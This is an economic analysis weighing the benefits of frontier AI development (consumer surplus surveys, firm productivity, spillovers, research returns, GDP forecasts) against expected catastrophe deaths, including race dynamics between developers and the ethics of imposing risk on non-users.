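If a rival would replace most of the benefits a developer gives its users, it may also replace most of the danger the developer creates. How much of that danger it would replace can change whether the developer's benefits offset the expected deaths.

If the same two developers' benefits last forever, then at a 3% discount rate the $100 billion a year is worth $3.33 trillion today and the $5 billion a year is worth $167 billion. The table compares these sums with the expected deaths of Americans, valued at $10 million each, under two hypothetical patterns of risk.

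| How the risks combine | One-time risk with both developers | Risk with only one | Net gain with both | Net gain with one | Net gain with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They partly add up | 0.05% | 0.04% | $1.63 trillion | $1.81 trillion | $0 |
| They almost wholly overlap | 0.2% | 0.198% | −$3.47 trillion | −$3.57 trillion | $0 |

When the risks partly add up, the industry does more good than harm, but each developer fails the net-benefit test on its own. Closing one would cost users $167 billion and avoid expected deaths valued at $340 billion. Closing the second as well would be a mistake, because the remaining developer provides a net gain of $1.81 trillion.

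When the risks overlap, the verdicts are reversed. Each of the two developers passes, because closing only one would cost users $167 billion and avoid expected deaths valued at just $68 billion. But together the two do $3.47 trillion more harm than good, and society avoids that loss only if both close.

Each calculation is right for a different decision. A regulator deciding on one company's licence should ask what happens if that company stops and the others carry on. Governments negotiating a general halt should compare the whole industry with no industry.

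Nobody should compare a share of the total on one side with the amount a developer adds on the other. In the second row, a developer could set half the users' gains, $1.67 trillion, against the $68 billion of risk it adds and find about 25 times as much good as harm. A critic could set the $167 billion of benefit the developer adds against half the total risk and find twenty times as much harm as good.

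### How replaceable are the leading developers?

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude put similar values on access to AI, so customers seem to treat the main chatbots as close substitutes. They asked people about giving up all such tools at once, so their totals measure the value of the whole industry and can't be credited to any one company.

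Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of what would remain if the closed developers stopped. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how long open models take to reach scores that closed ones reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

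Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla promotes open-source software and has an interest in the answer, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. The report concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. The best open model in its September comparison cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

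Open models used to be much further behind. According to the comparison in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in December 2024.

A lag can be converted into a rough sum of money. If better models raise the value of AI to its users by half every year, models from four months earlier are worth about 13% less to them than current models, and models from 93 days earlier about 10% less. If users get $100 billion of value a year from current models, they would lose $10 billion to $13 billion of it if the best open model replaced every closed developer. A single closed developer's counterfactual benefit should be smaller, because its customers could switch to another closed developer that is less far behind.

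These calculations assume that the followers would keep up their pace without the leader. If they learn from the leader's methods or train on its models' answers, they would slow down once it stopped. Its counterfactual benefit and its share of the risk would then both be larger than estimates based on the lag, though it isn't obvious how much larger.

The lag also varies by ability. Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the same were true of the abilities that could cause mass deaths, a halt by the closed developers would delay the danger longer than it delayed ordinary uses. That would favour a halt, though a delay of a few months would only postpone the risk unless someone used the time to make the models safer.

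### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Developers appeal to replaceability to explain why they don't slow down. Jones described the race to Gilson (2026) as "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In his account, each laboratory reasons that slowing down would not change what happens, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the description. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The laboratory in Jones's account considers only what to do if the others continue, not what to do if they stop.

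With the overlapping risks in the table, a developer that cares only about the net gain to society would do whatever its rival does. If the rival carries on, closing makes matters slightly worse, so the developer stays open, but if the rival has closed, staying open would do $3.57 trillion of net harm, so the developer closes too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and a promise that each side can verify may be enough to end the race. A developer that cares mainly about profit would carry on in either case, so somebody has to enforce the agreement or make racing less profitable. A charge for only the $68 billion of risk that each developer adds might be too small to deter it.

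A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals is harder to judge. If a careful developer's customers would otherwise go to a careless one, the careful developer could lower the total risk, and the counterfactual rule would give it credit for that. But its presence may also make its rivals hurry. Every developer has a motive to believe that it lowers the risk and to overlook its effect on rivals.

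### People who never agreed to the risk

Even a perfect account of benefits and risks leaves a moral objection. Many of the people who would die in a catastrophe have never used AI and were never asked to accept the risk.

Cost-benefit analysis rests on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change counts as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose 100 million Americans each gain $1,000 a year from using AI, and it exposes all 340 million Americans to a 0.002% yearly risk of death. At $10 million a life, the risk costs each person $200 a year. That leaves each user with a net gain of $800 and each of the other 240 million people with a loss of $200, for a total net gain of $32 billion a year. AI passes the test because each user could pay $480 to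 cover everyone else's losses and still be $320 ahead.

A philosopher who starts from rights would object to this. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that individuals have rights which a larger benefit to other people does not override. On this view, the users' $800 cannot justify a risk to their neighbours, just as the railway's customers could not consent to sparks burning someone else's hay.

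Defenders of Kaldor and Hicks reply that this would forbid almost everything. People drive to work, for example, without asking permission from the pedestrians they put at risk. Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most pedestrians benefit from driving because they also ride in cars and buy goods that arrive by lorry. The non-users in the example get nothing from AI, so exposing them to its risks would fail Hansson's test, though it could pass if enough of the benefits spread to them.

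Hicks also argued that if governments apply the test consistently to many decisions, the people who lose from one will probably gain from others, and almost everyone should end up better off. This argument is persuasive for roads and tariffs but weak for extinction, because people killed in a catastrophe cannot make up their loss from later decisions.

The better reply is that halting AI development also affects people who didn't agree to it. If AI would lead to a cure, some patients will die because others chose to halt development. Someone who believes in rights can say that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. That distinction matters when a company is deciding what to build, but it matters less when a government is choosing between two policies, because the government will be answerable for the deaths under either.

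The compensation test also depends on who holds the initial right. Suppose AI would bring someone $1 million in benefits and a 10% risk of death. They might want $3 million to accept that risk but have only $500,000 to pay to remove it. If people have a right not to be exposed, AI should not go ahead, because the benefits fall short of $3 million. If developers have a right to build, AI should continue, because $500,000 is less than the $1 million that stopping would cost. The sums are the same in both cases, so the test can't settle whether consent is required, and that has to be decided before choosing which figure to use.

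Paying people in advance would meet part of the objection. In the earlier example, this would cost $48 billion a year, or $200 for each of the 240 million non-users. Some of them would refuse at that price, but a developer can't exempt one person from a risk of extinction. If every refusal were a veto, no such risk could be acceptable. Usually, a legislature votes instead to accept a risk on its citizens' behalf. An American vote could do that for Americans, but not for the nearly 8 billion other people exposed to the same risk.

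## How much do users gain beyond what they pay?

The compensation example used a made-up gain of $1,000 a year for each AI user. A group of economists, several of them at Stanford, has tried to measure the real gain by asking people how much money they would need to go without AI for a month. Their latest estimate of American users' total consumer surplus is $183 billion a year.

### Paying people to give up chatbots

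Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed American adults who use generative AI, tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The researchers had 1,491 usable answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

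A single answer says little about the person who gave it, since someone who refuses $50 might want $60 or $6,000. But the share of people who refuse each offer traces out a demand curve, as the tolls on Dupuit's footbridge did. Dupuit's curve showed what people would pay, whereas this one shows their willingness to accept (WTA). The researchers fitted a logit curve, a standard model of yes-or-no choices, which can be written as

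share who keep AI when offered p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^b).

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and b sets how fast refusals fall as the offer rises. The average WTA is the area under the curve up to the highest offer, $500. It rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026.

That average already excludes what people pay. Someone who values AI at $100 a month and pays $20 for a subscription would need only $80 to go without it, because they would also save the $20.

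To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the average monthly valuation by 12 and by the number of users. With 115 million users, or 56% of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, the total was $172 billion a year. The same calculation for July 2025, with 99 million users, gave $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $20 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two.

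In a third survey, in July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a total of $183 billion. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users, who must have numbered at least 7 million. The average may have fallen because these new users value AI less than the people who took it up early.

It is more certain that users' gains are growing than how fast they are growing. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* dates the same $98 average to the end of 2024, when there were fewer users and the total was $97 billion. The April 2026 paper also gives two medians for 2025, $3.39 and $2.27.

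### A minority of users carries the total

The median gain in March 2026 was about $11 a month. Multiplying that by the number of users gives $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published total. The gap shows that a typical user gains little and that a minority of users receives nearly all the benefit. The $16 billion can't replace the published total, because a total has to include the gains of the people who benefit most.

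Of the people offered $500, 12% turned it down. Counted at exactly $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. If the researchers divided the offers evenly, about 270 people were offered $500 and about 33 refused. The fitted curve uses everyone's answers, but those few refusals are its only data at the top.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the $500 cap as conservative because some people would demand more. The cap also determines much of the result. The published median and average imply that b is about 0.41, and the area under a curve that flat is infinite, so the average keeps growing as the cap rises. The table applies different caps to the same curve.

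| Highest monthly value counted | Average per user per month | National total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $39 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (used in the study) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The same curve predicts that about 18% of users would refuse $500, 1.5 times the share who actually did. So the cap leaves out some of the keenest users' gains, but the curve seems to overstate their number.

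A refusal is also hard to interpret. A freelance programmer who relies on AI could easily lose more than $500 by going without it for a month. Someone else might refuse because they doubt the money is real or find the question irritating.

### Willingness to accept and willingness to pay

People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 thinks this is the main reason to distrust the Stanford figure of $172 billion. A 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay. Dividing the Stanford figure by seven gives about $24 billion. With further deductions for substitutes, work use and extreme answers, the blogger estimates about $25 billion, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

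Seven is probably too large a correction, because Horowitz and McConnell's average includes public goods such as clean air, for which the gap is especially wide. They found a ratio of about three for ordinary private goods, which would reduce the July 2026 total to roughly $61 billion.

Some other deductions are also doubtful. For example, the blogger halves the total because people without chatbots could still use search engines and ask colleagues. But survey respondents would have had those alternatives during their month without AI, so their answers should already allow for them.

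The blogger also asks why about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month for something worth $124.50 to them. Most of them have a free version, so turning down the subscription shows that the upgrade is worth less than $20 a month to them. It doesn't show how much they would mind losing the free version too.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend WTA on the ground that users already have the tools, which is reasonable if the policy would take the tools away. But people also already have whatever safety they enjoy, and the risk charge is based on what they would pay for a little more. Using WTA for chatbots and willingness to pay for safety therefore values the benefits more generously than the deaths. An analyst who uses WTA for both would have to raise the charge too, perhaps by a lot if the risk is large.

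### What real choices reveal

The surveys asked about hypothetical choices, and nobody actually gave up anything or received money. The answers could be too low, although economists often worry that people exaggerate when a question is hypothetical. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the researchers made real offers as when the offers were hypothetical. If the same were true of AI, the July 2026 total would be about $640 billion. Nothing shows that chatbots resemble Facebook in this respect, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that the survey valuations are too high.

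The way participants were recruited is a stronger reason to suspect an overestimate. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and about a quarter of the participants had a paid AI subscription. If the same share of all AI users subscribed, about 14% of adults would have a subscription, since 56% of adults use AI. Using credit and debit card records, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that only 2.9% of American consumers were paying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. An economist at the bank PNC estimates that about 2% of households subscribe to generative AI, according to CBS News.

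These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The Stanford researchers counted subscriptions paid for by employers, while the card records leave those out. The 2.9% in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) comes from 82 million consumers who used their cards at least 20 times in a month. Still, a fivefold gap suggests that the surveys attracted keener users than average. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', so a sample with too many regular users would inflate the total.

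Card payments also set a lower limit on what AI is worth to consumers. Nearly all the subscribers in Egan and colleagues' data paid $30 a month or less. If 2.9% of the roughly 270 million American adults pay $30 a month, they spend less than $3 billion a year. The value to consumers must be higher, because most of them use AI for free.

Egan and colleagues offer some support for the idea that users keep most of the value. They found that consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which one. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers were still paying it a year later, and switching increased when a major new model came out. Providers therefore can't easily raise prices, so the researchers expect consumers to capture a large share of the surplus. That fits with a surplus well above consumer spending, though it doesn't confirm the $183 billion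 figure.

The surveys also don't measure what users would lose if AI stopped altogether, because each person imagined giving it up while everyone else kept it. A student might want $200 to go without a chatbot because her classmates would still be using theirs, but lose much less if the whole class stopped. In an extreme case, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that many American students wanted payment to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid to have everyone at their university leave. Chatbots are surely more useful than TikTok, but part of their value at school and work may come from helping users keep up with other people.

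### Does the surplus still exceed revenue?

In a 2025 article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson compared their estimate of a $97 billion consumer surplus for 2024 with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The surplus was about 14 times the revenue. Their April 2026 paper compares a surplus of $172 billion with $14.2 billion, but the second figure comes from a July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending that year.

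Revenue has since grown much faster than the surplus. OpenAI's third-quarter sales were almost three times those of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. Its annualized revenue had not changed by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A surplus of $183 billion is only 1.4 times the $131 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic now take in together.

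But most of that money comes from businesses, while the Stanford surplus belongs to individuals. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. Egan and colleagues put consumers' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 20%. If that share hasn't changed, the two companies collect at most about $41 billion a year from consumers worldwide, and the surplus of American users alone is about 4.5 times that.

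| Estimate of American users' yearly surplus | Compared with $41 billion from consumers | Compared with $131 billion from all customers |
|---|---|---|
| $183 billion (July 2026 survey) | 4.5 times | 1.4 times |
| $61 billion (a third of that, to approximate willingness to pay) | 1.5 times | 0.5 times |
| $16 billion (median times users, March 2026) | 0.4 times | 0.1 times |

Among consumers, surplus therefore far exceeds revenue if the survey average is about right. It no longer does for the industry as a whole, and counting Google and Microsoft would lower all of these ratios of surplus to revenue. The revenue test leaves out less of the benefit to users than it did in 2024.

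### What firms gain from AI

Firms buy AI because they expect it to be worth more than it costs, so they gain a surplus too. This may appear as higher profits, lower prices for their customers, or easier work for their staff. Adding up the AI's output would overstate these gains.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions people can install, by only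 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do. If AI writes code ten times as fast but a person has to check every change, the checking limits how fast the work gets done. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

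Consumers may have gained less than 30%. Demirer and colleagues also studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Users could still have benefited by finding apps that suited them better, but a growing share of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether those apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. Their data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit to businesses.

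Studies of other kinds of work show a similar gap between individual tasks and whole firms. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart 2026) reviewed them for a Senate committee. In Denmark, surveys of 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024 found that chatbots saved users 2.8% of their time but had no measurable effect on pay or employment. A study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, but the smallest firms saw no significant gain.

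Another way to estimate the benefits is to value the time users save. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of American workers used language models at the end of 2025. If each of them saved 2.8% of their working time, the Danish figure, they would save about 1.1% of all hours worked. American workers earn roughly $14.5 trillion a year, so that time would be worth about $155 billion, before subtracting what their employers pay for the tools. The Danish figure predates today's models, which probably save more time.

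The productivity study suggests a larger sum. If firms that produce a quarter of American output became 4% more productive, output would rise by 1%, or about $290 billion a year. National statistics show little sign of so large a gain. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small in mid-2026 and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They trace the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

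None of these sums can simply be added to the $183 billion. Nearly half of the people in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, and a worker who wants $200 to give it up may already be including the value of the hours it saves her. Adding those hours as a gain to her employer would then count them twice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out the profits of AI companies and any effects on other people. Leaving out profits hardly matters at present, because Anthropic and OpenAI have operating losses.

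### How much risk the surplus can offset

If each life is valued at $10 million, the break-even risk for a gain of $183 billion a year is about 0.005% a year, or 1 in 19,000. Jones's 1% benchmark is higher, at 0.1% a year when spread evenly over ten years. The table shows how much of that 0.1% each estimate would offset.

| Yearly gain to American users | Amount | Break-even yearly risk | Share of Jones's benchmark offset |
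|---|---|---|---|
| Median times users, March 2026 | $16 billion | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| A third of the July 2026 total | $61 billion | 0.002% | 2% |
| July 2026 total | $183 billion | 0.005% | 5% |
| July 2026 total plus 1% of GDP for firms | $470 billion | 0.014% | 14% |
| July 2026 total times 3.5, as for Facebook | $640 billion | 0.019% | 19% |

Even the largest of these estimates is less than a fifth of the benchmark, and the highest ones have the weakest evidence. If the gain of $183 billion a year continued for 40 years, it would be worth about $4.2 trillion today at a 3% discount rate, enough to offset a one-time catastrophe risk of about 0.12%.

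For a sceptic who thinks the risk is much smaller, whether users' gains offset the expected damages can depend on which estimate of those gains is used. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% over ten years expects about $34 billion a year in damages. The July 2026 total is five times that amount, and even a third of the total is nearly twice the expected damages, but the median-based figure is only about half the expected damages.

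Users abroad gain too, but the surveys cover only the United States. Collis has compared the value of ten non-AI digital goods across countries. They were worth $2.5 trillion to users in the countries studied, including $1.29 trillion to Americans. If AI followed the same pattern, including the other countries would roughly double the surplus. But deaths abroad would then count too. Including them more than tripled the value of the lives at risk in the earlier illustration, so the break-even risk could easily fall.

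### Today's chatbots and more dangerous systems

Comparing the surplus with Jones's benchmark also assumes the same AI produces both. About 83% of surveyed users looked for information, 55% wanted practical guidance and 54% used AI for writing. Existing models already do all of this, so users would lose little of the $183 billion if training halted.

Models that developers keep for internal use give consumers no surplus. If most of the danger comes from those models, surveys of chatbot users can't measure what society gets in return for the risk.

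But stronger systems could be worth far more than chatbots. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe futures ranging from AI adding less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030 to an economy that grows by 15% a year. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers were consistent with an 8% rise in GDP by 2030. 8% of today's GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, more than 12 times the chatbot surplus.

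In the 15% scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. A system able to do that much would also be more capable of causing a catastrophe than the chatbots people use now. Its benefits should therefore be compared with its own risk, which may be far higher than theirs.

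## How much value reaches people who neither buy nor sell AI?

The surveys of chatbot users and the studies of firms cover people who use AI. People who don't use it can also benefit, for example when a hospital's AI detects their cancer early or a shop that uses AI lowers its prices. Economists call this an external benefit, or spillover. Developers earn nothing from it, so large spillovers could make AI worth far more than its revenue.

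Researchers disagree about how much value spills over. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, writes that developers and their customers "largely capture the benefits" of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties. He treats safety research as an exception, because anyone can use a published idea without leaving less of it for others. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, take nearly the opposite view of technologies such as electricity and the computer, whose inventors may have earned little compared with what society gained. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the 1% benchmark.)

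The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Jones and Summers compare inventors with everyone else, including customers, whereas Weil groups customers with developers. If customers receive most of the value that developers don't, both views are right and third parties get little.

### How value leaks out

Some of the value goes to others because rivals copy good ideas. Jones and Summers mention Henry Ford's assembly line, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist and Geoffrey Hinton's AI algorithms, all of which spread far beyond the people who devised them. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

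Workers also carry know-how from one employer to the next. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that the inflow of AI specialists contributes about 0.5% to firms' productivity, compared with 2% to 3% for information technology (IT) in earlier studies. But AI specialists are about 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%, so the AI spillover is roughly twice as large per worker. However, productive firms may simply attract more specialists, and firms pay for some of this knowledge in wages.

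When other developers imitate a leading model, they spread its risks as well as its benefits. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so imitators quickly get most of a leading model's abilities, including any that could help someone cause a catastrophe. An analyst who credits the original developer with the benefits of imitation should also charge it for the added risk.

AI also benefits people who neither buy nor sell it by making other goods and services cheaper. Suppose AI cuts an accountant's cost of preparing a tax return from $200 to $150, including what she pays for the AI, and competition brings her price down from $220 to $180. Her client gains $40 and she gains $10. Their total gain equals the $50 fall in her costs, however they divide it.

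Books offer some evidence of gains to people who may never use AI. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel of publishing between 2022 and 2025. The number of new titles tripled and their average quality fell, but the 1,000 best in each category each month were better than before. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers' consumer surplus could eventually rise by 25% to 50%. Demirer and colleagues found a less hopeful result for apps, where many new products did not increase total use.

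The best-measured gains may not depend on frontier AI. Imas also describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which breast screening with AI support found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under the standard method, and needed 44% fewer scan readings. The women gained without buying anything from the developer. But the screening system is specialised, like the X-ray program in the earlier example, so these gains can't offset the risk from frontier models.

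### Discoveries given away

Frontier models have also produced knowledge that anyone can use for free. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

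These results bring in no revenue, surveys that ask users to give up chatbots don't capture their value, and other ways of valuing them are hard to find. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did, and most mathematical proofs have no commercial use when they appear. Jones and Summers point out that nobody can easily say what calculus is worth, because it has so many uses. General relativity eventually became essential to satellite navigation, and the biotechnology industry depends on a way of copying genes that came from bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs.

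People might also have made the same discovery a little later without AI, in which case AI's contribution is only the value of having it sooner. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's finding was essentially the same as unpublished work by the team there. A discovery worth $1 billion a year forever is worth $33 billion today at a 3% discount rate. If people would have made it five years later anyway, AI's contribution is only $4.6 billion. It would take about 7,400 such discoveries to offset the $34 trillion of expected damages at the 1% benchmark.

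The spillover could still be large, because a single discovery as useful as calculus could be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. But nobody can identify such a discovery in advance.

### What innovators keep

The best-known estimate of how much value innovators keep comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He defined Schumpeterian profits as what firms earn from innovation beyond a normal return on their investment and risk. He used data on productivity, prices and profits in American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much firms kept of the gains from better technology and how much they passed on.

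Nordhaus found that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. Over the whole life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2%. For a gain that lasts forever, the two numbers combine roughly as

share kept = a × r ÷ (r + d),

where a is the share kept at first, d is the rate at which the profit shrinks, and r is the discount rate minus the economy's growth rate. With a at 7%, d at 20% and r at 9%, the result is 2.2%. With r at 3% it would be less than 1%, because most of the benefit to society arrives long after the profit has gone.

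Nordhaus's 2.2% is the share of the social gain that firms kept as extra profit, so dividing a firm's extra profit by 2.2% gives an estimate of that gain. People often divide revenue instead, but most revenue pays for costs. Suppose a firm sells $100 of software, spends $80 on staff and computing, and needs $15 to give its investors a normal return. Its extra profit is $5, which implies a social gain of $227. Dividing its revenue by 2.2% would give $4,545. The same mistake with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $131 billion a year gives nearly $6 trillion, a fifth of American GDP.

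Anthropic and OpenAI have operating losses, so they have no extra profit to divide by Nordhaus's ratio, and we can't yet use it to estimate how much society has gained from their work.

Nordhaus concluded that most of the other 98% went to consumers, many of whom bought the improved products at lower prices, rather than to third parties. For AI, the surveys of users already cover much of this consumer gain, so adding a Nordhaus-style spillover to consumer surplus would count that part twice.

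AI developers seem to lose their advantage faster than Nordhaus's innovators did. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year, and newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses. A developer's lead in ability lasts longer because it carries over to later models, but still shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year. If developers began with Nordhaus's 7% and their profits shrank that fast, they would keep about 1% of the gain. Their revenue may hold up better than their lead, because the study found no measurable decline within a year in the revenue a developer gained from moving ahead.

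Zhang and colleagues also estimate who gains when a developer improves its model. Buyers gain more than they pay, but some of the developer's extra profit comes at the expense of its rivals. The rivals' loss is about three-quarters of the buyers' gain beyond what they pay, so the improvement is worth only 17% more to society than to the developer. The estimate leaves out any danger from the model and any effect on third parties, including the people who use the software that the buyers make.

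### The return on research spending

Jones and Summers estimate the benefits of research across the whole economy instead of tracing each spillover. If the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed the same projects, it would save the 2.7% of GDP it normally spends on research. But it would reach each later level of productivity a year late, and so be about 1.8% poorer every year. At a 5% discount rate, losing 1.8% of GDP every year forever is equivalent to losing 36% of one year's GDP now. Dividing that 36% loss by the 2.7% saved gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research.

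The calculation accounts for firms that lose customers to an innovator, because it uses total GDP, and for failed projects, because it uses total research spending. But it assumes that the benefits arrive at once and that research causes all the growth. If the benefits took 20 years to arrive, each dollar of research would return $4.90. If new ideas were useful only when firms also bought new equipment, the return on research and equipment together could be as low as $4 per dollar. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure. Counting longer lives, quality improvements that inflation statistics miss, or benefits abroad can raise it above $20.

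These are averages, but a government deciding whether to allow more research needs to know the return on the next dollar. In their baseline calculation, Jones and Summers estimate that return at $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how quickly extra research runs into diminishing returns.

The high return depends heavily on other firms being able to use the new ideas. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of private research costs society $1.20 in labour and capital, and would return only $1.08 on average if technology didn't spill over between firms. When spillovers are included, almost all the research by firms whose technology spills over returns more than it costs, but those firms do only 59% of the total research.

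The $5 figure applies to AI only if AI research is as productive as American research has been on average. In that case, each dollar of research yields a net benefit of $4, and developers would have to spend $850 billion a year on research to offset the $3.4 trillion in expected annual damages at the 1% benchmark.

A more generous calculation includes equipment. Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts that the four largest American cloud companies would spend more than $500 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. At Jones and Summers's return of $4 per dollar spent on research and equipment together, $500 billion would produce a net benefit of $1.5 trillion, or 44% of those expected damages. At a risk of 0.1%, the benefit would be more than four times the expected damages. But it already includes the gains of developers and users, so it can't be added to their surplus.

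### Forecasts for the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity across the economy by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 14% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7%.

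Other forecasters expect AI to affect more tasks or save more on each. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) cites the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which expects AI to affect about 10% of GDP at first and 15% within two decades, with savings on labour rising from 25% to 40%. The group projects a 1.5% rise in GDP by 2035. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years.

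A gain of 1% of American GDP, or about $290 billion a year, offsets a yearly risk of about 0.009%. The table converts the forecasts in the same way, using today's GDP and $10 million per life. For the one-time risk, each gain is assumed to build up evenly over ten years and to benefit living people for 40 years in all, at a 3% discount rate.

| Forecast | Gain after ten years | Amount per year | Break-even yearly risk | Break-even one-time risk |
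|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | $190 billion | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | $435 billion | 0.013% | 0.24% |
| OECD, low | 4.1% | $1.2 trillion | 0.035% | 0.7% |
| OECD, high | 13.8% | $4 trillion | 0.12% | 2.2% |

Only the highest forecast would offset a one-time risk of 1%. Acemoglu's would offset about a tenth of that risk. All four forecasts combine gains to developers, users and third parties, so they give an upper limit on the output third parties could gain but not the amount they would get. They also count the whole rise in output as a benefit, although some of it would have to pay for the extra machines that produced it.

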